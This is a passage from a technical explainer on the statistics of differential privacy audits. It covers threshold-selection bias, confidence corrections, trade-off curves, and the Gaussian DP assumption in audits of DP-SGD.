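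The correction treats failures at different thresholds as if they never overlapped. Neighbouring thresholds share almost all of their errors, so the correction is much larger than necessary, and the excess grows with the size of the grid. Modi and colleagues found that the corrected bounds on their models were often negligible. They also proved that an auditor can't recover any of the resulting loss in the bound by interpolating between grid thresholds, because the largest ε on the interpolated curve always occurs at one of the original points.

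**Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz band.** The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the observed distribution of a sample can stray from the true one at any point. Applied to the scores of the runs without the canary, it gives

α ≤ (observed false positive rate) + √(ln(2/γ)/(2n))

for all thresholds simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − γ/2. The same holds for the false negative rate and the runs with the canary. The auditor can search every threshold, with no grid and no calibration runs. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* presents the band as an alternative that its authors had not seen in privacy auditing before.

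The added term is about 0.043 for n = 1,000, whatever the threshold. It has little effect in the middle of the distribution, and in the table the band does better than the Bonferroni correction at thresholds of 0.5 and 1. In the tails the effect is severe. At a threshold of 2, the band raises the observed false positive rate from 2.3% to 6.6%, while the Clopper–Pearson limit for a fixed threshold is 3.4%. Below a false positive rate of about 1%, the band gives almost no usable bound for this mechanism. The added term shrinks only with the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million runs per side.

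Dorseuil and colleagues borrow the **K-fold** method from cross-validation. The auditor splits the scores into K parts, chooses a threshold on one part, and computes the bound on all the others. Repeating this with each part in turn gives K bounds, and the auditor reports the largest. Because the auditor chooses among K bounds, each must have a failure probability of γ/K. With five folds and γ = 5%, each bound uses 80% of the runs at 99% confidence. For the patient count, this lowers the bound about as much as holding out half the runs, but the result depends less on a single split.

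The auditor must also choose among these methods before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is also a form of selection. Dorseuil and colleagues found that no method was best in every case and suggest K-fold as the default.

### Recomputed audits

Dorseuil and colleagues then repeated the main experiments of earlier audits, keeping the attack and the training and changing only the way of computing the bound. Four of these audits either train a model many times or treat the scores as if they came from separate runs:

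- Jagielski and colleagues attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, with a holdout for the threshold.
- Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 from the white-box position, with a crafted canary gradient in every step.
- Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) used only the final model, but started the training from weights chosen to make the canary easy to detect.
- Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025) also used only the final model and its initial weights, and inserted crafted gradients during training.

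The last three chose the best threshold using the same scores. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions. The confidence level is 99% for the audit by Jagielski and colleagues and 95% for the others.

| Audit | Theoretical ε | Bound with the original method | Best valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 (K-fold) |
| | 4 | 0.69 | 0.88 (K-fold) |
| | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 (K-fold) |
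| Nasr and colleagues | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 (K-fold) |
| | 4 | 3.11 | 1.84 (DKW) |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 (DKW) |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 (DKW) |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 (DKW) |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 (K-fold) |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 (DKW) |
| | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 (DKW) |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 (K-fold) |

The original method of Jagielski and colleagues was already valid, and K-fold improved on it by up to 40%. The lower bounds reported at ε = 8 are small partly because the number of runs limits how large a bound can be. Dorseuil and colleagues planted four copies of the canary, so the maximum of 4.54 that 500 runs allow must be divided by four, which leaves about 1.1.

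For the other three audits, the correction always lowers the bound, and it matters most where the theoretical ε is small. At ε = 1 the white-box audit by Nasr and colleagues loses 93% of its bound. The uncorrected bound was very noisy, averaging 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.62 across the repetitions. At ε = 4 the average falls from 3.11 to 1.84. The other valid methods give even smaller averages, with 1.43 for K-fold, 0.92 for a holdout and 0.55 for the Bonferroni correction.

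The DKW band does better here than the patient count would suggest, and some bounds in the table exceed the ceiling for their number of runs. For example, Annamalai and De Cristofaro had 500 models per side, for which the formula in step 5 gives a ceiling of about 4.9. Both effects occur because these three audits assume a Gaussian trade-off curve, convert the two limits into μ, and read off ε at δ = 10⁻⁵. Under that assumption, a threshold in the middle of the score distribution, where the band is tight, is as informative as one in the tail.

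### How much of the drop is bias

These corrected figures show how much leakage the scores support at the stated confidence level. They don't show that DP-SGD leaks less than the earlier audits suggested. Dorseuil and colleagues still regard the uncorrected numbers as informative estimates, but not as certified lower bounds. The distinction matters for claims of tightness because, for theoretical ε values of 4 and above, the uncorrected white-box bounds reach 78% to 88% of the theoretical ε, while the corrected ones reach 46% to 75%.

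The drop overstates the bias because the valid methods are conservative. In the simulation, none of them gave a bound above the true μ in more than 0.42% of audits, although a valid method is allowed 5%. Even the fixed threshold, which involves no selection, did so in less than 0.3%. Most of this conservatism comes from how the procedure combines its two limits. Each limit leaves a margin of about two standard errors, and the bound is too high only if the sum of the two sampling errors exceeds the sum of the margins. When the standard errors are equal, this happens about 0.3% of the time. A sharper valid method would therefore give results somewhere between the two columns of the table, but it is not yet known where.

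Dorseuil and colleagues also couldn't measure miscoverage on the real models, because the attacks on those models are not optimal and the true ε is unknown. They report in their abstract that earlier audits violate the theoretical bounds up to four times more often than the audits' confidence level implies, but the factor of four comes from the simulated Gaussian mechanism.

An inflated bound is sometimes the cautious choice. Modi and colleagues designed a defence that filters suspicious records out of DP-SGD training, and they wanted to show that audits of the filtered training give low values. Their main results use the uncorrected search because it makes the defence look worse, and an appendix gives the corrected figures. An auditor who accuses someone of a privacy violation needs the valid bound, because an inflated one would favour the accusation.

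Two alternatives to the Clopper–Pearson limits give higher bounds with fewer runs. Lu and colleagues put a single limit on the ratio of the two rates (the Katz-log interval), which avoids combining two separate margins. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* starts from a prior distribution over the two error rates and reports a credible interval for ε. Nasr and colleagues (2023) doubt that either method offers the same guarantee as Clopper–Pearson, because the Katz-log interval may not be valid when δ is above zero and it is unclear how the numerical approximation in the Bayesian method translates into a statistically sound lower bound.

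## Why does one threshold not determine the whole trade-off curve?

The corrections in the previous section deal with sampling error. Even if the auditor knew both error rates of a threshold attack exactly, the lower bound on ε could still be far below the true value, and most of the mechanism's trade-off curve would still be unknown.

### What one point says about the curve

A threshold attack gives the auditor one measured point, which lies on or above the trade-off curve. An attacker who chooses at random between the threshold attack and always guessing "non-member" can reach any point on the straight line from (0, 1) to the measured point. Mixing the attack with always guessing "member" reaches the line from the measured point to (1, 0). The true curve therefore lies on or below these two lines. Dong and colleagues use the same randomization argument to prove that every trade-off curve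 is convex.

The measured point doesn't determine how far below the lines the curve lies. At a threshold of 0.5, the two lines for the patient count form the trade-off curve of a randomised response that gives the true answer 69.1% of the time and has an ε of 0.81. The Gaussian mechanism has a curve through the same point but an ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who knows only that both error rates are 30.9% can't tell which mechanism produced them. A valid lower bound on ε must hold for both, so it can't exceed 0.81.

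### The region that gives the true ε

Write P for the distribution of outputs without the canary and Q for the distribution with it, with densities p and q. For an attack that guesses "member" on a region S, the privacy inequality is

Q(S) − e^ε · P(S) ≤ δ.

As with the hockey-stick divergence, the left side is largest when S consists of exactly the outputs whose likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds e^ε.

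For a given δ, the true ε (in this direction) is the value at which the largest TPR − e^ε·FPR over all attacks equals δ. An attack reaches this maximum only if it guesses "member" where the output is more than e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it, and "non-member" where the output is less than e^ε times as likely. The guess doesn't matter when the ratio is exactly e^ε. Any other attack gives a true-positive bound below the true ε. For the true-negative bound to equal the true ε in the other direction, the attack must guess "non-member" exactly where the output is more than e^ε times as likely without the canary, again ignoring ties.

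By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding the likelihood ratio at any level gives a point on the trade-off curve. That point gives the true ε for only one value of δ. A different δ has a different ε, so it needs a different threshold.

For two normal distributions with unit variance and means 0 and μ, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(μx − μ²/2). It exceeds e^ε when x is above

t = μ/2 + ε/μ,

a formula that appears in the proof by Dong and colleagues of the privacy profile for Gaussian noise. With μ = 1 and ε = 4.38, the threshold is 4.88. The table shows what other thresholds give for the patient count. The last two columns show the δ for which each threshold is the right one, and the true ε at that δ.

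| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | Bound on ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | δ for which the threshold is optimal | True ε at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 1.94 | 0.057 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 2.82 | 0.0063 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.13% | 3.74 | 0.0003 | 3.5 |
| 4.88 | 0.000053% | 0.0052% | 4.38 | 0.00001 | 4.38 |
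| 5.5 | 0.0000019% | 0.00034% | 0 | 0.0000006 | 5 |

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the attack gives a bound of 4.38 only at a threshold near 4.88 or, by symmetry, near −3.88, where the true-negative bound gives the same value. At 4.88, the attack guesses "member" in only about one run in 19,000 even with the canary present. Above a threshold of about 5.26, the true positive rate is smaller than δ and the bound drops to zero. Every row of the table is a point on the true curve, so the attacks that give smaller bounds here are still good attacks for other values of δ.

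The true-positive bound is the logarithm of (TPR − δ)/FPR, which is the steepness of the straight line from (0, 1 − δ) on the vertical axis through the attack's point. As the threshold rises from 0.5, the attack's point moves up the curve towards (0, 1). The line gets steeper until it is tangent to the curve, then becomes shallower again. The logarithm of the tangent's steepness is the true ε, and a smooth curve has only one point where a line from (0, 1 − δ) is tangent to it.

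Nasr and colleagues give a similar example, a Gaussian mechanism whose true ε is 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attack with a false positive rate of about 23% gives a bound of only 0.3, and they point out that an auditor might wrongly conclude that the privacy analysis is loose. The attack already has the lowest false negative rate that Gaussian noise allows at that false positive rate, so no other attack with the same false positive rate could give a higher bound.

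Auditors sometimes choose the threshold with the largest advantage, TPR − FPR. For the patient count this is 0.5, which is optimal for ε = 0 but gives the weakest bound for δ = 10⁻⁵ among the thresholds in the table that give one. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026), an audit of two synthetic data generators, chose its threshold this way on validation data and still reached a tight result because it converted the error rates into μ, which is the same at every threshold on a Gaussian curve.

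The advantage is also an incomplete measure of risk. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing the noise to meet a target advantage can strengthen attacks at low false positive rates. For example, the patient count with Gaussian noise and the randomised response with 69.1% true answers both have a largest advantage of 0.38. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best attack detects 9.2% of canaries under Gaussian noise and 2.2% under randomised response.

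### Laplace noise gives the right ε at many thresholds

Suppose the program that releases the patient count adds Laplace noise of scale 1, whose density is e^(−|x|)/2, instead of Gaussian noise. The likelihood ratio is then e^(2x − 1) for outputs between 0 and 1. Above 1 it stays at e, and below 0 it stays at 1/e. For any threshold t of 1 or more,

FPR = e^(−t)/2 and TPR = e^(1 − t)/2,

so the ratio of the two rates is e and the bound at δ = 0 is exactly 1. This is the true ε. An auditor who happens to pick 1, 1.7 or 3 gets the same answer, and with a threshold of 1 the false positive rate is a comfortable 18.4%.

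Yet the auditor still doesn't know the curve. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, state the Laplace curve in closed form, and for this noise it has three pieces:

- β = 1 − e·α for false positive rates below 18.4%;
- β = 1/(4e·α) for rates from 18.4% to 50%;
- β = (1 − α)/e for rates above 50%.

Randomised response with ε = 1 has the curve max{1 − e·α, (1 − α)/e}. The curve for Laplace noise has the same first and last pieces, and every threshold of 1 or more gives a point on the first piece. The curves differ only in between. At a false positive rate of 26.9%, the best attack misses 34.2% of canaries under Laplace noise and 26.9% under randomised response. With even prior odds, the best attack accuracy is 69.7% under Laplace noise and 73.1% under randomised response.

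Recovering ε does not recover the whole trade-off curve. If an auditor finds ε = 1 at δ = 0 using the worst-case canary and score, no attack can do better than the randomised-response curve. But the mechanism's own curve may lie above that one, and Dong and colleagues note that the Laplace curve is not the curve of any (ε, δ) pair. To see the difference, the auditor needs a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, where the bound falls below the true ε. A threshold of 0.5, for instance, gives a bound of only 0.83.

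### A rare leak that a middle threshold misses

Suppose a program prints a random number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the data, except that if the canary is in the dataset, the program instead publishes the canary's full record in one run out of a thousand. The attack's score is the printed number, or 2 if the program publishes the record.

At the median threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 50% and the true positive rate is 50.05%. The lower bound on ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 0.001, so the program looks almost perfectly private. Applying a threshold of 2 to the same scores from the same runs gives a false positive rate of zero and a true positive rate of 0.1%, which makes the bound infinite for any δ below 0.001. The median threshold groups the revealing outputs with half of the harmless ones, which outnumber them about 500 to 1.

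More runs barely improve the bound from the median threshold. With 95% confidence limits, it would take about 16 million runs per side to get any bound above zero, and that bound could never exceed 0.001. With a threshold fixed at 2, an auditor who sees the expected number of publications can report a bound of about 0.24 after 10,000 runs per side and about 3.1 after 100,000. The auditor still needs enough runs for the leak to happen, and with 1,000 canary runs there is a 37% chance of never seeing the record.

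The example is artificial, but differential privacy uses δ to limit this kind of event. A milder version occurs when DP-SGD includes the canary in only a small fraction of batches, because the canary then has no effect on most of the scores.

### When a higher score is not always stronger evidence

In all the examples so far, the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, so the best "member" region for any δ is everything above some cut-off. This can fail if a canary sometimes lowers the score. Suppose it shifts the score up by 1 in half of the runs and down by 1 in the other half, with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Scores then cluster around 0 without the canary and around −1 and +1 with it, so very low scores are as strong evidence of membership as very high ones.

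An attack that guesses "member" above a single cut-off misses nearly all the canaries that push the score down. Its largest advantage is 0.43, at a cut-off of about 0.56. An attack that guesses "member" whenever the score is above 0.56 or below -0.56 has an advantage of 0.87. This two-sided attack has a false positive rate of 6.1% and misses 7% of canaries, while the best single cut-off with the same false positive rate misses 52%. Plotting the error rates at every single cut-off would therefore give a curve far above the true trade-off curve.

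However, using a single cut-off barely weakens the true-positive bound on ε. It halves both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so at 0.56 both attacks give a bound of 2.72. Under Gaussian noise, by contrast, a middle threshold gives a point exactly on the curve but a poor bound on ε.

A single cut-off can also underestimate ε itself. Cauchy noise has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²), and its tails are so heavy that an extreme output is almost equally likely with and without the canary. If the canary shifts the output by 1, the likelihood ratio rises to a peak of 2.62 at an output of about 1.62, then falls back towards 1. The true ε at δ = 0 is the logarithm of this peak, 0.96. The best single cut-off is at 1, where the true positive rate is 50%, the false positive rate is 25% and the lower bound on ε is 0.69. Guessing "member" only for outputs between 1.1 and 2.2 raises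 the bound to 0.91, and narrower bands around the peak can bring it arbitrarily close to 0.96.

Replacing the score with one that rises with the likelihood ratio solves this. For the canary with random sign, the distance from 0 is such a score. *Breaking the Communication-Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoff with f-Differential Privacy* (2023) similarly relabels the outputs of discrete mechanisms so that the ratio changes in only one direction, which the post-processing property allows.

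An auditor who doesn't know the two densities has to estimate their ratio. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) uses kernel density estimation, which smooths the observed scores into a density. It also offers a simpler classifier that assumes both score distributions are normal with equal variance, which amounts to using a single threshold on the score. The paper reports that this classifier often remains powerful when the scores deviate moderately from normality. The scores from the random-sign canary deviate much more than that.

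### When trying every threshold recovers the curve

Kulynych and colleagues prove a general version of the sweep over thresholds for mechanisms whose worst case is a known pair of discrete distributions. They threshold the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead of an arbitrary score. For each false positive rate α, they use the lowest threshold that the log ratio exceeds with probability at most α when the canary is absent. When the log ratio equals the threshold, the attack guesses "member" with the probability needed to bring the false positive rate up to α. Varying α from 0 to 1 traces the whole curve.

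For mechanisms with few possible outputs, such as randomised response, most points on the trade-off curve come from tests that decide some cases by a coin toss. An auditor can fill in these points by joining the measured ones with straight lines.

A sweep over the cut-offs of an ordinary score gives the same result if the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. For a number released with added noise, Dong and colleagues give an exact criterion. A one-sided cut-off is optimal at every false positive rate and for every size of shift if and only if the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Gaussian and Laplace noise satisfy this and Cauchy noise doesn't. In the log-concave case the curve is

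T(α) = F(F⁻¹(1 − α) − s),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise and s is the size of the shift. With F = Φ and s = μ, this is the formula for the Gaussian curve.

The score must also keep all the evidence in the output, and the canary must be the worst case at every false positive rate. For Gaussian noise on a single number, Dong and colleagues show that any pair of neighbours that changes the true answer by the largest possible amount is worst at every rate. In general, different pairs can be worst at different rates. The lowest points across all the pairs' trade-off curves may then not form a convex curve, in which case no single pair of datasets could produce them.

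Even if the likelihood ratio rises and falls, the sweep collects enough information as long as the auditor combines the thresholds. The error rates at all thresholds together determine the full distribution of the score with and without the canary. The differences between the rates at 1.1 and 2.2 give the probability that the score lands between them in each case, which is enough for the Cauchy example. Koskela and Mohammadi build on this by sorting the scores into many bins instead of two. If the auditor knows the probabilities exactly, splitting every bin in two never makes the result worse.

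### The same (ε, δ) pair, different curves

An auditor who finds the optimal threshold for δ = 10⁻⁵ still learns only one (ε, δ) pair, and mechanisms with the same pair can protect people very differently. The table compares three mechanisms with ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵: randomised response, Laplace noise of scale 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation about 3.7 times the largest change one record can cause (μ ≈ 0.27). The entries are the lowest false negative rates any attack can reach.

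| False positive rate | Randomised response | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 84.5% |
| 25% | 32.0% | 36.8% | 65.8% |
| 50% | 18.4% | 18.4% | 39.4% |

The best attack is right 73% of the time against randomised response and 55% of the time against Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise protects less well than the other two mechanisms only at false positive rates below about 0.015%, and the pair (1, 10⁻⁵) describes its behaviour in that range.

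Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Calibration Point*, measure how much such differences can matter. They consider an attacker who has some prior belief that the canary is in the data and makes the guess most likely to be right. Their measure of excess vulnerability is the largest drop in the attacker's error probability, over all priors, when a second mechanism replaces the first. If it is zero, the second mechanism is at least as private as the first at every point of the curve.

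The trade-off curves for Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and Laplace noise of scale 1 cross, so neither mechanism is better everywhere. Switching from Gaussian to Laplace noise weakens privacy by at most 0.005, while switching the other way weakens it by up to 0.034. By this measure Laplace noise is safer, although Gaussian noise protects slightly better against an attacker whose prior belief is close to even odds.

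The differences are larger for DP-SGD. Kaissis and colleagues plot two settings of the noise and the sampling rate that both satisfy (4, 0.08) but have clearly different privacy profiles. They then compare a baseline that samples each record with probability 1% for 500 steps with settings that sample between 4% and 90% of the records for 534 to 1,500 steps, adjusting the noise so that every setting satisfies (8, 10⁻⁵). The excess vulnerability over the baseline rises to about 0.12 and is largest at high sampling rates and many steps. Current advice for training accurate private models is to use such settings.

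In another comparison, with all settings at (4, 10⁻⁵), an excess vulnerability of 0.12 corresponds to a 15% increase in vulnerability to attacks that reconstruct a training record. The reconstruction figures are theoretical upper bounds, but actual attacks almost reach them. A developer could end up in this range by enlarging the batches to fill the available GPU memory and adding noise to keep the reported (ε, δ) unchanged. A perfect audit at δ = 10⁻⁵ would return the same ε before and after the change.

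Reporting the true positive rate at one low false positive rate, a common alternative to reporting ε, also describes only one point on the curve. Kaissis and colleagues object that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as low, so they can choose the rate at which a new attack looks best. Kulynych and colleagues nevertheless recommend choosing the noise to limit the true positive rate at a stated false positive rate, such as 1%, 5% or 10%, because they regard detection at low false positive rates as the relevant threat. That target is sensible for a developer who has decided which attacks to worry about, but the rest of the curve still needs to be checked, because two mechanisms that meet the same target at 1% can differ at 0.01%.

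## When can one threshold stand for the whole curve?

If an auditor knows that the trade-off curve belongs to a particular one-parameter family, one pair of error rates is enough to find the parameter, and with it the rest of the curve. Nasr and colleagues built their 2023 audit of DP-SGD on this idea, using the family of Gaussian curves G_μ. They compare it to estimating the mean and variance of normally distributed data from a small sample, then calculating how likely extreme values are without having seen any.

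### Why μ is the same at every threshold

Suppose the scores follow N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it, and the attack guesses "member" when the score is at least z. Then

- FPR = 1 − Φ(z/σ), so Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) = z/σ;
- FNR = Φ((z − 1)/σ), so Φ⁻¹(FNR) = (z − 1)/σ;
- Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR) = z/σ − (z − 1)/σ = 1/σ = μ.

The threshold cancels, so the formula gives the same result at any threshold. For the patient count, where σ is 1, a threshold of 0.5 makes both error rates 30.9%, and the formula gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A threshold of 2 gives error rates of 2.3% and 84.1%, and the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1.

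The auditor then puts μ into the privacy profile of Gaussian noise and solves for ε at the chosen δ. For μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 4.38, the true value. The direct formula gives 0.81 from the same error rates at a threshold of 0.5.

With a finite number of runs, the auditor uses the Clopper–Pearson upper limits ᾱ and β̄ instead of the exact rates:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄).

The right side falls when either limit rises, so the bound on μ holds with the same confidence as the limits. For the patient count with 1,000 runs per side and a threshold fixed at 0.5, both limits are about 0.339. This gives μ ≥ 0.83, which converts to ε ≥ 3.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The direct bound on ε from the same counts was 0.67, and no fixed threshold could raise it much above 1.4.

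With finite samples the threshold still matters, because the confidence limits are looser in the tails. At a threshold of 2, the same 1,000 runs give only μ ≥ 0.73, and at 4.88 they would most likely give no bound. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* reports that choosing the threshold that maximised the estimated μ on validation data sometimes selected a very low threshold with a very high false positive rate, and the bound on the test data then fell to zero.

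### What the assumption saves

The direct bound at δ = 10⁻⁵ has to come from rare outputs, while the μ formula gets the same information from common ones. Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches on the worst case for DP-SGD, where the dataset contains only the canary and the attacker sees every update. The direct bound needed 100 million observations to come close to the theoretical ε, while the bound through μ needed 1,000. On the two distributions of the patient count, the theoretically optimal threshold for the direct bound still gave a bound of zero after 5,000 observations.

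### The white-box results

In a white-box audit, every training step can supply a score, so an observation doesn't require a whole training run. Nasr and colleagues used a canary gradient that was zero everywhere except in one coordinate, where it equalled the clipping bound C. At every step, the auditor computed one noisy sum without the canary and one with it, and took the component of each along the canary. The other examples' gradients should have almost no component in that direction. The score is then noise alone without the canary, and noise plus a fixed shift with it. After rescaling, these are the two normal distributions in the derivation. Two training runs of 2,500 steps supply 2,500 scores of each kind.

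These scores measure the leakage of one step, while the claimed ε covers the whole run. Gaussian guarantees are easy to combine, since steps with parameters μ₁, …, μ_T together satisfy

μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²).

DP-SGD selects its batches at random, which takes the curve of a step outside the Gaussian family. Nasr and colleagues therefore put the canary into every step, converted the resulting bound into a noise level, and used a numerical accountant to compute the leakage of a full run with that noise. Their audit measures the clipping and the noise but relies on the accountant's calculation for the benefit of random batches.

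The table gives their 2023 results, at 95% confidence, for a Wide ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They chose the thresholds on the same scores that they used to compute the bounds. Dorseuil and colleagues later corrected this, and in their rerun at a theoretical ε of 16, the bound fell from 14.08 to 11.95.

| Theoretical ε | Direct bound | Through the curve, Clopper–Pearson | Through the curve, Bayesian |
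|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

Most of the improvement comes from the assumed curve, not the choice of interval. The figures were similar for a smaller network, a dataset of shopping records, and images made of random pixels with random labels. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set, the 2021 audit by Nasr, Song and colleagues had given a lower bound below 1 for a theoretical ε of 8.

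Audits with weaker attackers gave smaller lower bounds on ε. When the attacker could insert only images, not gradients, a crafted image still gave nearly tight bounds on the Wide ResNet for ε below 10. These bounds used only the first 250 of the 2,500 steps, which gave a higher figure than the full run. Nasr and colleagues had no explanation for this. In a black-box audit with 1,000 models per side, the bound for a theoretical ε of 8 was about 1.6 on the Wide ResNet and no better than zero on the random images.

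Other auditors quickly adopted the method. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (2025) lists audits that used it to test training from adversarially chosen starting weights, compare implementations of DP-SGD, and study the effect of shuffling the data.

### The Bayesian variant

The last column of the table adapts the method of *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, by Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues. The method uses the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), for each error rate. After k errors in n runs, the posterior is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). Multiplying the two posteriors gives a joint distribution over the false positive and false negative rates.

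For any candidate ε, (ε, δ)-differential privacy allows only the error rates in a certain region of this plane. The probability mass inside that region is the probability that the attack's error rates are compatible with that ε. This probability grows with ε, and the values of ε at which it reaches 5% and 95% are the endpoints of a 90% credible interval.

In one example, an attack misses 35 of 100 canaries and raises 25 false alarms in 100 runs without a canary. Separate intervals for the two error rates give a range for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, while the joint distribution gives 0.522 to 1.268. The first range is wider because the separate intervals form a rectangle in the plane of the two rates, and the range must include the rectangle's corners. It therefore covers 99.8% of the probability, although the auditor asked for 90%. In a simulation of an attack with 60% accuracy, estimating ε to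 within 0.15 took about 1,500 samples with Clopper–Pearson limits and just over 500 with the joint distribution.

Nasr and colleagues replaced the (ε, δ) region with the region between a Gaussian curve and its mirror image. The posterior mass inside that region gives a credible interval for μ, which they then convert to ε. Computing the mass requires numerical integration, which Koskela and Mohammadi found unstable for other families of curves. In their tests, two different integration routines accepted a curve known to be wrong. They also say that Nasr and colleagues mostly avoided the integral by computing Bayesian limits for each error rate and putting them into the formula for μ.

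### If the curve is not Gaussian

A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private exactly when it satisfies every pair (ε, δ(ε)) on the Gaussian privacy profile. So when an auditor refutes μ-Gaussian privacy, at least one of these pairs must fail, but not necessarily the one with δ = 10⁻⁵. For instance, an attack with equal error rates gives its most direct evidence at ε = 0, where it shows that δ must be at least TPR − FPR. It gives much less information about small values of δ.

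Randomised response with ε = 1 shows how far off the conversion can be. At the corner of its curve, both error rates are 1/(1 + e) ≈ 26.9%. The formula gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(0.731) − Φ⁻¹(0.269) ≈ 0.616 + 0.616 ≈ 1.23.

For δ = 10⁻⁵, this converts to an ε of about 5.6. The true ε is 1.

More data would not expose the mistake. With 1,000 runs per side and the expected number of errors, the Clopper–Pearson limits give μ ≥ 1.06 and a converted "lower bound" of 4.7, supposedly at 95% confidence. As the number of runs increases, this bound rises towards 5.6. An auditor could therefore conclude that a correct program leaks several times more than claimed, even if the counts are right and the threshold was fixed in advance.

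The value of μ itself is right. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, prove that every mechanism with a given ε at δ = 0 satisfies Gaussian privacy with

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)),

which is 1.23 for ε = 1. The Gaussian curve for this μ touches the curve of randomised response at the corner and lies below it at all other error rates except the two ends. As a guarantee, 1.23 is therefore valid but pessimistic, especially at low false positive rates, and so is the ε of 5.6 derived from it. As a lower bound, 5.6 is false. The conversion from μ to ε preserves an upper bound for any mechanism, but it preserves a lower bound only if the true curve is Gaussian, or close enough to Gaussian at the chosen δ.

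Two of the 2026 papers differ here. Dorseuil and colleagues write that any valid transformation of a bound keeps its confidence level, and they convert from μ to ε on that basis. This is correct within the Gaussian family, which they use as their running example. Modi and colleagues call the step "GDP extrapolation" and want auditors to treat it as a heuristic whenever the true curve is not Gaussian. The second position is safer for an audit of unfamiliar code, because correcting for the choice of threshold does not fix a wrong assumption about the curve.

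### Why the assumption often suits DP-SGD

The case for inferring the whole curve from one threshold rests on how DP-SGD behaves, and doesn't extend to randomised response. A single DP-SGD step adds Gaussian noise to a sum of gradients. If the step always includes the canary and the canary's gradient has length C, the step's curve is exactly Gaussian with μ = 1/σ. For a full run with random batches, Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem: under suitable conditions, the combined curve of many steps that each leak little approaches a Gaussian one, much as a sum of many small random quantities approaches a normal distribution.

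A limit theorem does not determine how good the fit is after 400 steps or 2,000. Nasr and colleagues warn that relying on the limit can seriously underestimate the privacy loss. Gomez and colleagues avoid the limit by computing the curve numerically, finding the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies on or below the computed curve everywhere, and measuring the remaining gap. Their measure, regret, is the same as the excess vulnerability of Kaissis and colleagues. The regret is about 0.001 for a run with σ = 9.4, a sampling rate of 33% and 2,000 steps, compared with 0.058 for randomised response with ε = 1.

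In the settings they tried, more steps and more noise always improved the fit, while the sampling rate had an irregular effect. Their rule of thumb is that σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps keep the regret below 0.01, so the best Gaussian curve overstates an attacker's advantage by at most two percentage points. They also report that the curves agree closely on logarithmic scales, where differences in the tails would be visible.

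This applies to an attacker who sees every step. Modi and colleagues give a small example to show that the argument fails if the program releases only its final output. Suppose that the first stage of a program draws a number from N(0, 1). If the number is negative, the second stage ignores the data and releases a fresh draw from N(0, 1). Otherwise, it releases a draw from N(0, 1) if the canary is absent and from N(1, 1) if it is present. Both stages are Gaussian mechanisms. But with the canary, the final output is an even mixture of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), and the likelihood ratio

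½ + ½ e^(x − ½)

never falls below one half, however low the output x. For a Gaussian curve it would fall towards zero, so no value of μ fits.

In this example, a threshold of 0 gives μ ≈ 0.44, which converts to ε = 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The true ε is 3.5, so 1.7 is a valid lower bound. A high enough threshold would give an invalid one, because μ keeps rising towards 1 as the threshold rises, and μ = 1 converts to ε = 4.4. The same mixture arises when DP-SGD samples the canary into half of its batches. The two audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro and by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot used only the final model and its starting weights, so the central limit theorem does not cover them. Their ε values, corrected or not, depend on an assumption that nobody has proved for that setting.

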